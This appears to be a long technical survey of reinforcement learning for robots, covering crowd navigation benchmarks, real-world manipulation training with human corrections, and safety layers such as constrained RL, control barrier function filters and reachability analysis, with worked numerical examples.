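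A robot can also decide quickly in a large crowd and still decide badly. *Towards Adaptive Interaction Strategies for Human Companion Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a simulated robot that accompanies a user through a crowd. As the number of pedestrians rose from 5 to 20, the robot's planning time rose only from 9.9 to 11.9 milliseconds, but its success rate fell from 81% to 26%.

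*Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) suggests that attention becomes diluted in dense crowds. In SARL's formula, a person with a score of 2 gets 65% of the total weight among four others with scores of 0, but only 27% among twenty. Malmir and colleagues try to limit this dilution by giving the lowest-scoring people no weight in one of the network's two attention layers.

Malmir and colleagues' results also show that avoiding the freezing robot problem can increase the risk of collisions. In 30,000 simulated episodes, their policy ran out of time in fewer than 0.5% at every crowd size. But it hit a pedestrian in 4.5% of episodes with five people in a 10-metre square room, and in 17.4% with ten people. The robot could not reverse, because its sensors face forward, and the reward deducted 50 points for running out of time, the same as for a collision. Training therefore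 did little to encourage waiting when it was unclear whether the way ahead was safe.

### Which comparisons with planners are fair

Many papers report that learned policies beat ORCA by a wide margin. How wide depends on whether the simulated pedestrians react to the robot, as the SARL experiments show:

| Method | Success when people ignore the robot | Success when people avoid the robot | Travel time when people avoid the robot |
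|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 43% | 99% | 12.3 s |
| CADRL | 78% | 94% | 10.8 s |
| SARL | 100% | 99% | 10.6 s |

ORCA does only half of the avoiding, so it fails when nobody cooperates, while SARL has trained for this situation. A planner designed for people who never yield could make the robot do all the avoiding. When people did cooperate, ORCA succeeded as often as SARL and never came uncomfortably close to anyone, but it was 1.7 seconds slower. The results without cooperation are useful evidence about inattentive pedestrians, but they do not show that learning beats planning in general.

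Yao and colleagues offer a better comparison by including an MPC planner that accounts for uncertainty in its forecasts and does not need people to do half of the avoiding. Among people who ignored the robot, the planner succeeded in 74% of runs, against 97% for their policy. The gap is large, but the planner collided in 26% of runs and timed out in fewer than 1%, which suggests that it was tuned to keep moving rather than wait. A more cautious version might have had fewer collisions but more delays. The comparison also has no planner like SICNav, which models how people respond.

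Zhang and colleagues compared a learned policy with a version of ORCA that receives the true position and velocity of every pedestrian, so they describe this version as an upper bound on what reactive planning can achieve. ORCA's advantage in information is limited, because the policy also receives the relative positions and velocities of its nearest neighbours and summary figures calculated from the whole crowd. With 11 people in a 3-metre square, the policy reached its goal without a collision 96% of the time and ORCA 95%. With 21 people, more than in the policy's training, the figures were 86% and 75%.

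That is some of the best evidence for learning in dense crowds, although it comes entirely from simulation. The densest test had 2.3 people per square metre. By Zhang and colleagues' count, the original tests of CADRL, SARL and several later policies had at most 0.1.

Comparisons between learned policies can also mislead. Wolfram and colleagues tested the learned policy SARL among five pedestrians walking at 0.5 metres per second. The published version succeeded 37% of the time. After they retrained and tuned it for their own simulator and robot, it succeeded 59% of the time, while their new policy reached 93%. Comparing the new policy only with the published version would have overstated the improvement considerably. During training, they also gave extra information about pedestrians to the critic, the network that estimates the value of each situation. This is legitimate because the robot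 does not need the critic after training.

In the same test, the new policy's success rate fell from 93% to 59% when the five pedestrians walked at 1.3 metres per second, a normal pace. Wolfram and colleagues attribute the drop to the robot's map, which reaches only 2.5 metres in each direction. Someone walking at that speed reaches the robot from the edge of the map in less than two seconds.

### What real robots have shown

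Most research in this field is done in simulation. Kabir and Mysorewala, who reviewed more than 100 papers, name the transfer from simulation to real robots as one of its main difficulties. Of the nine earlier methods that Malmir and colleagues list, six had run on a physical robot. Most of the nine are well known, so the share across the whole literature could be quite different. Robot tests can also show very little. For both SARL and DS-RNN, the evidence was a video, with no count of successes and failures.

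The clearest count of successes and failures for these designs comes from Liu and colleagues, who ran CrowdNav++ 18 times on a small wheeled robot in 2022. One to four people walked around it in a 5-metre square, a density of at most 0.16 people per square metre. They were members of the researchers' own lab, and they walked slowly because the robot's top speed was 0.5 metres per second. The robot succeeded in 15 runs and hit a wall in the other three after turning too widely. It hit no people, but a policy that hits someone in one run out of ten on average would still have a 15% chance of hitting no one in 18 runs.

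More recent trials are more ambitious, but they have not produced better counts of runs and collisions. Apart from DR-MPC, a hybrid of RL and model predictive control, the strongest is probably Yao and colleagues' deployment on a large outdoor terrace. They transferred their policy straight from simulation to an inexpensive wheeled robot whose laser scanner updated only about six times a second. The robot moved through both sparse and very dense groups of people and covered distances of more than 20 metres. The researchers document this with photographs and video, but they do not report the number of runs, the collision rate or a measured crowd density, or say whether the people around the robot knew about the experiment.

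Wolfram and colleagues had people repeatedly cross in front of their four-legged robot to disrupt it. The robot slowed down, briefly reversed when necessary and reached its goal without a collision. These people knew what the robot was and were deliberately testing it, so the trial was demanding but unrepresentative of ordinary crowds. Wolfram and colleagues also do not report the number of runs.

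*FlashNav* (2026) reports that policies trained in less than a minute guided four different robots to their goals in all 20 counted trials, but those trials had only stationary obstacles. In other, uncounted runs, the robots also avoided people who stepped into their path. Malmir and colleagues used a real robot with virtual pedestrians, which tests the software and motors but not the robot's ability to detect people. In *Point of View* (2026), a real robot moved among real pedestrians, but it replayed fixed paths, one from an RL policy and one from the dynamic window approach. That study can show which path people prefer, but not how well the policy reacts to them.

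Planners have a better-documented record among real people. Samavi and colleagues' lab and outdoor trials of their planner, SICNav, were far more extensive than any of these trials of learned policies, although the planner's latest version also relied on learned forecasts.

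## The case for learning manipulation by trial and error

The case for RL is stronger in manipulation than in navigation because a robot arm can practise the real task on a workbench, where its failures involve real friction instead of a simulator's approximation. Policies for moving through crowds mostly learn among simulated pedestrians. The evidence for manipulation is also better, because researchers can count successes and failures on real hardware.

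### Why contact is hard to model

Moving a robot arm through empty space is mostly a geometry problem. When the robot pushes a memory card into a slot, however, each point of contact can separate, stick or slide, and each case has its own equations. Two points of contact allow nine combinations. If the combination can change at every step, a five-step plan has about 59,000 possible sequences and a ten-step plan has about 3.5 billion. Luo and colleagues give this exponential growth as a reason why planners that search through contact sequences quickly become impractical. These planners also need to know exactly where each part is, which is difficult when the gripper hides the slot from the camera.

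Some tasks are even harder to model. Luo and colleagues trained an arm to knock a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip without toppling it. A planner would need to model a flexible whip moving through air at high speed and the friction between the blocks. RL learned the task without such a model, starting from 30 demonstrations, while a person marked each attempt as a success or failure and rebuilt the tower.

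Engineers already insert connectors with conventional methods, such as compliant grippers and scripted search motions. Luo and colleagues object that these methods often need separate development for each task. Their method also trains a new policy for each task, but usually in an hour or two of supervised practice. They write that their policies greatly outperform hand-designed controllers, but they compare them only with other learned policies, so the results don't show that RL beats a well-engineered insertion routine.

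### How a policy can outdo its demonstrators

The discount factor gives RL an incentive to finish quickly, which imitation learning lacks. RL can also combine the best parts of different attempts. Suppose an operator demonstrates the memory-card task twice. In the first demonstration, the approach takes 2 seconds and the insertion takes 6. In the second, the approach takes 4 seconds and the insertion takes 3. With ten steps per second and a discount factor of 0.97, the returns are 0.09 and 0.12. But if both demonstrations pass through the same position above the slot, the value of that position will come to reflect the faster insertion. The policy can then learn to combine the 2-second approach with the 3-second insertion, completing the task in 5 seconds for a return of 0.22, which neither demonstration achieved.

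The policy also becomes more reliable by practising recovery from its own mistakes. Luo and colleagues plotted the gripper's positions as the policy learned to insert the memory card. The positions gradually formed a funnel, wide at the start and narrow at the slot. Inside the funnel, the estimated value dropped sharply when the action changed slightly, which suggests that the policy had learned which corrections mattered. Imitation learning with human corrections produced a more scattered pattern. When the researchers forced the gripper open during other tasks, the RL policies reached for the object again, but this was a demonstration and the researchers gave no success count.

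Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, found that their RL policies inserted a USB plug and closed a bin faster than their human operators did. The operators were controlling the arm remotely, so this doesn't show that the robot is faster than a person using their own hands.

### Large-scale practice and domain randomisation

Early successes needed a great deal of practice. QT-Opt, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, learned to pick up objects from about 580,000 grasp attempts by real robots. It then succeeded in 96% of its attempts to grasp unfamiliar objects.

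OpenAI trained its Rubik's cube hand (2019) in simulation instead. Conventional software computed which faces to turn, and the learned policy controlled the fingers. The hand solved the cube about 60% of the time, but only 20% from the hardest starting positions.

The hand relied on domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's settings so that the policy can't depend on any exact value. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

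average over ξ of J_sim(π, ξ)

where ξ is a set of simulator settings, such as friction, mass and motor delay, and J_sim is the expected return under those settings. If nobody knows how slippery the real cube is, the simulator can draw a new friction value for each practice run from a wide range. A policy that works across the whole range will probably work on the real cube too. The price is that it may handle the cube more cautiously than a policy trained for the correct friction. Randomisation also can't prepare a policy for something that the simulator leaves out altogether, such as a cable that catches on a finger.

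### A training run on a real robot

HIL-SERL, the system that Luo and colleagues used for the memory card, reduced the practice needed for one task to a few hours on one or two arms. Recent systems such as *ReF-HIL* (2026) still start in much the same way, with 20 demonstrations followed by corrections made with a 3D mouse.

A run begins with training the success detector. An operator drives the arm through the task about ten times and collects roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes about five minutes. A network trained on these examples usually classifies more than 95% of test examples correctly. The policy can still learn to produce whatever the detector mistakes for success, so the researchers add examples of such mistakes when necessary. Zhao and colleagues also retrain the detector during the run whenever the operator corrects it.

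The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts practising. HIL-SERL uses an off-policy actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, and the critic is the network that estimates Q. "Off-policy" means the critic can learn from actions that the current policy did not choose, including human actions and the robot's attempts from an hour ago. The system stores all these steps in replay buffers and reuses them many times, which saves a lot of robot time.

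At the start of each attempt, the arm usually moves to a random position within a small area. The policy receives the gripper's position relative to that starting point. Its input is therefore much the same whether the gripper is moved two centimetres to the left or the slot is moved two centimetres to the right. This helped the trained policy insert the memory card even when someone moved the motherboard during the attempt.

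When the operator takes over, HIL-SERL stores the correction in both the demonstration buffer and the buffer of the robot's own experience. Since each training batch draws equally from the two, the critic trains on corrections more often than on ordinary steps. The operator intervenes frequently at first and less as the policy improves.

If the operator repeatedly takes over and finishes the task, a reward follows even when the policy was about to fail, so the critic can overestimate the value of the positions that led to the takeover. Luo and colleagues therefore advise against repeated long interventions that end in success, and found that specific corrections worked better.

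They tested each of the following policies in 100 trials:

| Task | Training | Success: imitation | Success: RL | Time: imitation | Time: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install a solid-state drive | 1 h | 79% | 100% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
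| Whip out a Jenga block | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% | – | – |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 h | 46% | 100% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |

For the first four tasks, the imitation policy had the same number of practice episodes as RL and a similar amount of human correction. Corrections are impractical for the whip and the pan, so it had 50 demonstrations for the whip and 200 for the pan.

The researchers also ran RL with 200 demonstrations and no corrections. It still reached 100% with the pan, but only 48% with the memory card and 0% with the dashboard panel. Corrections therefore seem to matter most when the arm has to adjust continuously during contact.

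### What a 100% success rate covers

These policies worked with one set of parts in a small area. The starting position typically varied by 2 to 4 centimetres, and by at most 8. In several tasks, including the timing belt, a person reset the parts after each attempt. Luo and colleagues say they did not randomise the tasks extensively or test the method in unstructured environments.

Other laboratories have measured lower success rates for HIL-SERL in some tests. Zhao and colleagues ran it in larger workspaces, where objects could move by up to 30 centimetres and the gripper could rotate freely. In 15 trials per task, it closed a bin 14 times but never hung a decorative knot on a hook. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured 90% success for HIL-SERL on USB insertion and an average of 84% over five tasks.

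Both groups were comparing HIL-SERL with their own methods, which they had more reason to tune. But Zhao and colleagues gave HIL-SERL the same network design and training settings as their method. The most likely explanation is that learning takes longer when there is more space to explore, and an hour of practice was not always enough.

### Learning from imperfect corrections

Human corrections are often inconsistent. Zhao and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 20 demonstrations of the knot task. Operators picked up the knot in much the same way, but their actions varied widely during the precise parts of the task. A policy that copied every correction would learn this inconsistency too.

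Their method, SiLRI, lets the policy depart further from human behaviour where humans are less consistent:

|π(s) − β(s)| ≤ κσ(s)

Here π(s) is the policy's action in state s, β(s) is the average human action there, and σ(s) measures how much human actions vary. The constant κ sets how strict the limit is. If κ is 6 and human actions vary by 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, the policy may differ from the average by up to 0.12, and if they vary by 0.1, it may differ by up to 0.6.

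In practice, SiLRI applies this rule through a weight λ(s), which a separate network learns for each state. The policy minimises, up to a scaling factor,

−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) |π(s) − β(s)|²

The first term favours actions with a high estimated return, and the second favours human-like actions. The weight on the second term rises when the policy breaks the limit and falls when it stays within it. In a cabinet-opening task, the average weight rose above 1 early in training and later settled at about 0.3. The policy relied on human behaviour while its value estimates were poor, then on those estimates once they had improved.

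On the knot task, SiLRI reached a stable 100% success rate after an hour of training. Imitation learning with corrections started well but fell to 40% as it received more poor corrections. In the final test, SiLRI succeeded in all 15 trials and imitation learning in eight. When the researchers moved the knot just before the robot grasped it, SiLRI also succeeded in only eight trials.

Zhao and colleagues then compared training by a skilled operator with training by an unskilled one, on a task where the arm pushes a T-shaped block. The skilled operator needed 99 steps per attempt and the unskilled one 125. SiLRI's success rate averaged about 74% and varied little between the operators, while imitation's averaged 63% and varied much more. The comparison used only one training run per operator, so it is weak evidence about operators in general.

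The timing of corrections also matters. Zhao and colleagues found that intervening after every small mistake slowed learning and made the policy depend on help. They advise the operator to complete the first three to five attempts, then leave the robot alone even when it strays badly. If it strays twice at the same point, the operator steps in earlier on the next attempt. After five failures in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task again. This advice assumes the robot can make mistakes without breaking anything.

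A takeover can also teach the policy what to avoid. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats each takeover as a preference for the human's action over the one the policy proposed. On a bell-pressing task, policies trained without these preferences tended to move quickly sideways near the bell, which could tip it over. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict whether the operator would take over at the next step, and penalised the policy for actions likely to lead to a takeover.

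Yin and colleagues tested this on a robot hand with 16 joints. With the operator's controls disabled, the hand picked up a cube in all 30 trials, compared with 25 for a similar RL method without the prediction. The hardest task was to open a drawer, place an object inside and close it. The hand succeeded in 17 of 20 trials, compared with 12 for the other method. The objects started within the same marked area as in the demonstrations, and the study had only one operator and one training run per method and task.

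Other researchers are trying to automate the operator's job. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single recorded demonstration to guide the arm back when it strays or gets stuck. After eight minutes of training, the policy inserted a USB plug in all 50 test episodes, but the starting positions did not vary. In tests by Lin and colleagues, the same method succeeded 88% of the time on USB insertion and 74% on average.

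Lin and colleagues' system learns when to let the policy act, when to steer it toward a demonstrated path and when to use a program written for the task. It averaged 90% success with a human intervention rate of 0.8%, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL. Some of the operator's work therefore shifts to preparing demonstrations and writing programs.

### Improving a policy that already works

HIL-SERL trains a new policy for every task. A newer approach starts with a policy trained on many demonstrations, then uses RL to make it faster and more reliable. *RL-100* (2025), by Lei, Li and colleagues, is one example.

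*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, applied this approach to a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model had trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations by many kinds of robot. The method, RECAP, collects a batch of attempts on the new task, some with human corrections, and labels each as a success or failure. It then trains a value function to predict how much longer the robot needs to finish.

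Suppose the value function predicts that the robot needs another 400 steps to make an espresso, and 50 steps later it predicts 300. The robot has made 100 steps of progress in 50, which is better than expected, so RECAP labels those actions "good". The model trains on both good and bad actions, with the label as an extra input. When the robot works on its own, RECAP sets the label to "good", which makes the model more likely to choose actions of that kind.

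On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. These runs are closer to ordinary work than repeated trials with one connector are. But halving a 10% failure rate, for example, would still leave one failure in every 20 attempts.

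Physical Intelligence has since introduced RL tokens, a method that leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small RL policy that uses its output. After at most a few hours of practice, the robot completed the most precise stages of four tasks up to three times as fast.

Yu, Huey and colleagues moved the practice back into simulation with SCORE, described in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026). They first trained a base policy for each of eight tasks on 90 to 170 real demonstrations with a robot hand. This policy takes the observation and a set of random numbers, z, and produces an action. Different values of z can produce different ways of doing the task, some faster or more precise than others. SCORE leaves the base policy unchanged and uses RL in simulation to learn which z to choose:

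action = base policy(observation, z) + small correction

Without the correction, the robot can perform only actions that the base policy can already produce. Yu and colleagues tested this strict version separately. The average success rate on real hardware rose from 37.8% to 79.2% with the strict version and to 89.9% with the correction:

| Task | Trials | Base policy | Strict version | With correction |
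|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a bottle | 24 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 47% | 87% | 100% |
| Pinch a cube | 20 | 30% | 75% | 100% |
| Screw in a light bulb | 8 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Place a plate in a rack | 20 | 50% | 65% | 90% |
| Pick up a credit card | 10 | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Pour a ball into a cup | 9 | 11% | 67% | 89% |
| Push a ball into a goal | 15 | 13% | 60% | 60% |

The improvement is large, but the averages give eight trials with the light bulb the same weight as 24 with the bottle. On several tasks, the robot also faced less variation than in simulation. The credit card, for instance, always started in the same place.

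A comparison with unrestricted RL shows why the restriction helps. Unrestricted RL succeeded 62% of the time in simulation but only 18% on the real robot, worse than the base policy. In the ball-pushing task, it learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball, which worked because of errors in how the simulator handled contact. The base policy had learned from real demonstrations, so its actions were less likely to depend on such errors.

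The restriction also limits what SCORE can learn. SCORE adapted a bottle-grasping policy, which already made some pinching movements, to pick up a carrot with 67% success, but it could not adapt a cup-grasping policy that had no suitable pinch. When the cube demonstrations included deliberate misses and recoveries, the base policy did no better, but SCORE's success rate rose from 40% to 100%. Demonstrations of mistakes can therefore be useful if they also show how to recover.

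### What counts as success

Yu and colleagues count a grasp as successful when the cube is 20 centimetres above the table, and a pour as successful when the ball is inside the cup. Like HIL-SERL's detector, these criteria measure the object's final state, not how hard the robot pressed or whether it would have moved safely around someone reaching into the workspace.

Studies also treat human help differently. Zhao and colleagues count an attempt as successful only if the robot completes it without assistance, even during training. Luo and colleagues note that the training curve for imitation with corrections probably overstates the policy's ability, because operators often rescued it. Yin and colleagues allowed only emergency stops during their final tests and counted drops, timeouts and movements outside the workspace as failures. Their success rates are therefore a better measure of unsupervised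 work than a training curve, although a person still stood by to stop the robot.

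## The case for a learned policy inside a separate safety layer

A reward for the final result doesn't measure how the robot got there, so advocates of a separate safety layer don't want to rely on it for safety. They let the policy learn the skill, which is hard to write down, and write the limits on force, speed and distance as explicit conditions. A small program checks each action against those conditions before the robot carries it out. Engineers can inspect this program without understanding the network, and they don't have to change it when they retrain the network.

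*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) defines safe execution as respecting explicit constraints. This makes safety checkable, but it leaves out any harm the constraints don't cover.

Designers can apply limits during training, with constrained RL, or while the robot is working, with a safety filter. Constrained RL trains the policy to stay within the limits, but usually nothing stops the policy if it exceeds them. A safety filter can block an action whatever the policy has learned.

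### Limits on average cost during training

Constrained RL describes the task as a constrained Markov decision process. This is the usual RL problem of states, actions and rewards, with a separate cost for each step. For the delivery robot, the cost might be 1 for each second it spends too close to someone and 50 for knocking someone over. Training looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_r(π)  subject to  J_c(π) ≤ b

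where J_r is the expected return, J_c is the expected total cost of a trip and b is the limit.

The Lagrangian method, a common way to solve this, turns the limit into a penalty and adjusts the penalty's weight, λ, as training goes on. The program improves the policy on

J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − b)

and then updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − b))

Here η is a small step size. Suppose b is 1 and η is 0.1. If the average cost of recent trips is 3, λ rises by 0.2, and the next round of training puts more weight on avoiding cost. If the average falls to 0.5, λ falls by 0.05. The designer chooses a limit with a plain meaning, such as one second of intrusion per trip, and the program finds the penalty needed to enforce it. SiLRI adjusts its weight on human-like actions in much the same way. Yao and colleagues also used constrained RL to train their policy for crowds, which allows for unreliable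 forecasts.

The weakness is that J_c is an average. If the robot knocks someone over on one trip in 100, at a cost of 50, and has no cost on the other 99, the average cost is 0.5, which is within the limit of 1. The Lagrangian update then lowers λ, so training puts less weight on safety. The robot could knock someone over on one trip in 50 and still meet the limit.

A designer can set a separate, much lower limit for collisions, or limit the average cost of the worst 1% of trips, which is 50 in this example. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) lists several such risk-sensitive and probabilistic constraints. These constraints still depend on the rare accident occurring during training. A batch of 100 trips has a 37% chance of containing no such accident, in which case its estimated cost is zero.

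Liu and colleagues also object that these methods often break the constraints during training. That is tolerable in a simulator but not on a robot that keeps learning at work. Muraccioli and colleagues add that the limits hold only statistically and weaken in unfamiliar situations, and that changing a limit means retraining the policy.

### A filter for one robot and one person

A run-time filter checks every action instead of an average. Many filters use a control barrier function, which is a number h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. Suppose a person is walking toward the delivery robot at 1 metre per second, and the gap between them, d, must not fall below 0.5 metres. Then

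h = d − 0.5

The filter requires that h never shrinks too fast for the room that is left:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The gain α sets how cautious the filter is. With α at 1 per second, the gap can close at up to 1.5 metres per second when there are 1.5 metres to spare, but at only 0.1 metres per second when there are 0.1 metres to spare. The permitted closing speed falls to zero at the edge, so h can't become negative as long as the condition holds.

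If the robot drives toward the person at speed v, the gap closes at v + 1. The condition becomes v + 1 ≤ d − 0.5, or

v ≤ d − 1.5

The filter picks the permitted speed closest to the one the policy proposed. If the policy keeps proposing 0.8 metres per second, the results are:

| Gap | Highest permitted speed | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 1.5 m/s | Drives at 0.8 m/s, as proposed |
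| 2.0 m | 0.5 m/s | Slows to 0.5 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0 | Stops |
| 1.2 m | −0.3 m/s | Backs away at 0.3 m/s |
| 0.5 m | −1.0 m/s | Backs away as fast as the person approaches |

With a wall behind it, the robot can't back away, so at 1.2 metres it has no permitted speed. The same happens without a wall if two people approach from opposite ends of the corridor and each is 1.2 metres away, because the robot would have to retreat from both at once.

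With more directions of movement and more limits, the filter solves a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem that computers can solve very quickly:

minimise |u − u_policy|²  subject to one linear condition for each limit

where u is the action sent to the robot and u_policy is the action the policy proposed. ORCA solves a similar problem, but without a learned proposal to start from.

The corridor example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. Muraccioli and colleagues avoid this assumption by limiting acceleration. In one setting of their method, the condition for a joint approaching its upper limit is

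acceleration ≤ −k × speed + (k²/4) × (distance to the limit)

Suppose k is 10 per second and the joint is 0.1 radians from its limit. If it is moving at 0.2 radians per second, it may still accelerate at up to 0.5 radians per second squared. If it is moving at 0.5 radians per second, it must decelerate at 2.5 radians per second squared or more.

### Recognising when it is too late to stop

Whether a robot can avoid a collision depends on its speed and its ability to brake and steer, as well as its distance from the obstacle. A robot driving at 1.5 metres per second that can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 1.125 metres to stop, so it will hit a wall 1 metre ahead if it can't steer away.

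Reachability analysis works out which states still allow a safe continuation. It computes a value V that is positive if the robot can stay safe and negative if, under the assumed models, a collision is unavoidable. In the wall example, V is 1 − 1.125, or −0.125. This calculation is too slow to repeat whenever the robot's surroundings change. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, therefore trains networks in advance to approximate it:

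V = gap to the nearest obstacle − correction for the robot's motion

The network learns only the correction, which can't be negative, so even a badly wrong network can't classify a position inside a detected obstacle as safe. But it can underestimate the distance needed to stop. If it predicts a correction of 0.9 metres in front of the wall, V is 0.1 and the robot appears safe.

Derajić uses the learned value as a barrier in a filter and as a condition on the last step of an MPC plan, so that a short plan doesn't lead the robot somewhere it can't escape. In simulation and experiments on ground and flying robots, these methods avoided collisions better than geometric and hand-designed alternatives, especially with moving obstacles or short plans. The most complex systems had 13 state variables, while a seven-joint arm has 14 joint positions and velocities, before counting the object it holds.

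ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold", treats the set of safe states as a surface and converts every action the policy takes into a movement along it, instead of correcting actions afterwards. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), written by the method's developers, compares this to moving on a sphere. A point that always moves along the surface stays on the sphere, whichever direction it takes.

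To build the surface, the method writes each limit as an equation. The limit on the gap becomes

0.5 − d + μ = 0,  with μ ≥ 0

where μ is the room to spare. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) gives the resulting command as a sum of three parts:

safe action = correction for drift + correction for error + B(s) × policy's action

The matrix B(s) contains the directions that keep the equations true in state s. The policy can therefore explore at random without needing a backup policy or having to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Liu and colleagues used ATACOM to continue training a policy on a real air-hockey robot, whose arm had to strike a puck quickly without breaking its constraints. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* puts the same layer around vision-language-action models and uses spheres around critical parts of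 the robot to measure distances. These models are far too large to inspect, so a layer that doesn't depend on how they work internally is especially attractive.

ATACOM's guarantees depend on a model of how the robot moves, and violations can't be exactly zero because a digital controller acts in steps. ATACOM also can't control people, so *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) separates the variables that the robot controls from those it doesn't. The Robohub article gives the example of prey that avoids each predator at every step but is still trapped by the group. A crowd leaving a station could box in a robot in the same way without meaning to.

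### What filters have achieved on real robots

Muraccioli and colleagues offer some of the most detailed hardware evidence. Their filter, Acc-CBF-QP, works with an existing policy without retraining. They tested it on a seven-joint arm, using a publicly available policy that had learned to reach for targets without any safety constraints. In ordinary use, the filter did not measurably change the arm's path, within a margin of half a millimetre. When the researchers started the arm from a position the policy had not trained with, the policy alone drove a joint past its limit and triggered an emergency shutdown. With the filter, the arm stayed within its limits.

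Their other robot was a walking humanoid, the Unitree H1, whose policy had already learned limits in training. The training method, Constraints as Terminations, may end a practice attempt when the robot breaks a limit, so the policy loses any later reward. The researchers then counted violations per second on the real robot, with the policy alone and with two versions of the filter. One version stays as close as possible to the policy's torques, the other to the accelerations those torques would produce:

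| Limit | Policy alone | Filter matching torque | Filter matching acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The first column is strong evidence that limits learned in training can fail on hardware, because the policy had trained with the torque limits and still broke them about nine times a second. The 92% fall in total violations is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from torque violations, which a simple cap on each motor's torque would also have removed. Speed-limit violations fell only slightly with one version of the filter and rose with the other.

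A simulated test gives better evidence that the filter does more than a torque cap. The researchers ordered the humanoid to walk faster than it could manage, in 200 trials for each controller. With capped torques, it still exceeded its joint limits or hit its own body. With the filter it did neither, and it lasted a median of 3.1 seconds instead of 2.6, but every filtered run ended in a fall. The filter's limits protect the robot's joints and stop its limbs from hitting each other, but they don't prevent it from falling on someone.

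Another approach uses the filter during training and removes it afterwards. *CBF-RL* (Ames, 2025) corrects unsafe actions in simulation and also rewards the policy for choosing safer ones. A Unitree G1 humanoid then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. Ames reports faster learning, whereas Muraccioli and colleagues warn that strict limits in training can restrict exploration and slow learning. Both can be true, because the effect on learning speed depends on whether the filter blocks useless actions or useful ones. Without a filter at run time, though, the robot again depends on what the network has learned, and engineers no longer have a separate program to inspect.

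### When the guarantee does not hold

A barrier function's safety guarantee holds only if the filter's measurements and predictions are correct and a permitted action exists. The corridor example shows how much room the robot needs to allow for small errors.

Suppose a person is walking at 1.3 metres per second, but the filter is set for 1. The robot backs away too slowly, and the gap shrinks toward 0.2 metres instead of 0.5. If the speed is right but the sensor overestimates the gap by 0.2 metres, the gap shrinks toward 0.3. With both errors, it shrinks toward zero.

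Muraccioli and colleagues prove a similar bound for their joint limits. If the model's error is at most δ, the robot can exceed its speed limit by at most about δ/k, where k is the filter's gain. The bound is useful only if engineers know δ. The manufacturer's model of the humanoid was wrong by more than 8 kilograms, over a tenth of the robot's weight. The researchers improved the model and added a program that estimates unexpected forces, but the estimate lags when a foot hits the ground. This lag probably contributed to the remaining violations.

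A higher gain shrinks the effect of errors but makes the filter intervene later. If α is 2 in the corridor example, the 0.3 error in walking speed reduces the gap to 0.35 metres instead of 0.2. But when the person is 2 metres away, the filter lets the robot drive at 2 metres per second instead of 0.5, so the robot will have to brake much harder.

The designer could instead assume the worst case for how people will move. If anyone might suddenly run at 3 metres per second, the original condition becomes v ≤ d − 3.5, and the robot has to retreat from everyone within 3.5 metres. This is the freezing robot problem again, because a safety layer, like a planner, needs a forecast of what people will do.

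A filter can also cause a deadlock. If someone stands between the robot and its goal and the policy keeps proposing to drive straight ahead, the filter slows the robot to a stop half a metre from them. The robot stays there because the filter only selects the safe action closest to the policy's proposal and does not plan a way around. The robot meets its own definition of safety but may be blocking the corridor.

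*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) identifies deadlock and the lack of a permitted action as core problems for barrier filters. One remedy for the latter is to add a slack variable, a number z that loosens the limit at a price:

minimise |v − v_policy|² + ρz²  subject to  v ≤ d − 1.5 + z

The problem now always has a solution, even with a wall behind the robot. But the limit has become a penalty, and someone has to choose ρ, much as they would choose a penalty in a reward.

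Muraccioli and colleagues used simpler fallbacks. When the humanoid's filter found no permitted action, it either damped the joints' motion or went back to the policy's commands with capped torque. This happened only on uneven ground in simulation, at a rate of about 5% for the version that matches torque and 11% for the other. Neither fallback keeps the formal guarantee, and the second returns control to the policy the filter was meant to check. A wheeled robot can usually stop, which is a much better fallback unless the robot is in the middle of a road.

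Perception is a harder problem because the safety filter often relies on the same perception system as the policy. If the cameras miss a person, the filter has no barrier function for that person. The delivery robot in Tallinn misread a traffic signal, and a filter that relied on the same reading would have let it cross.

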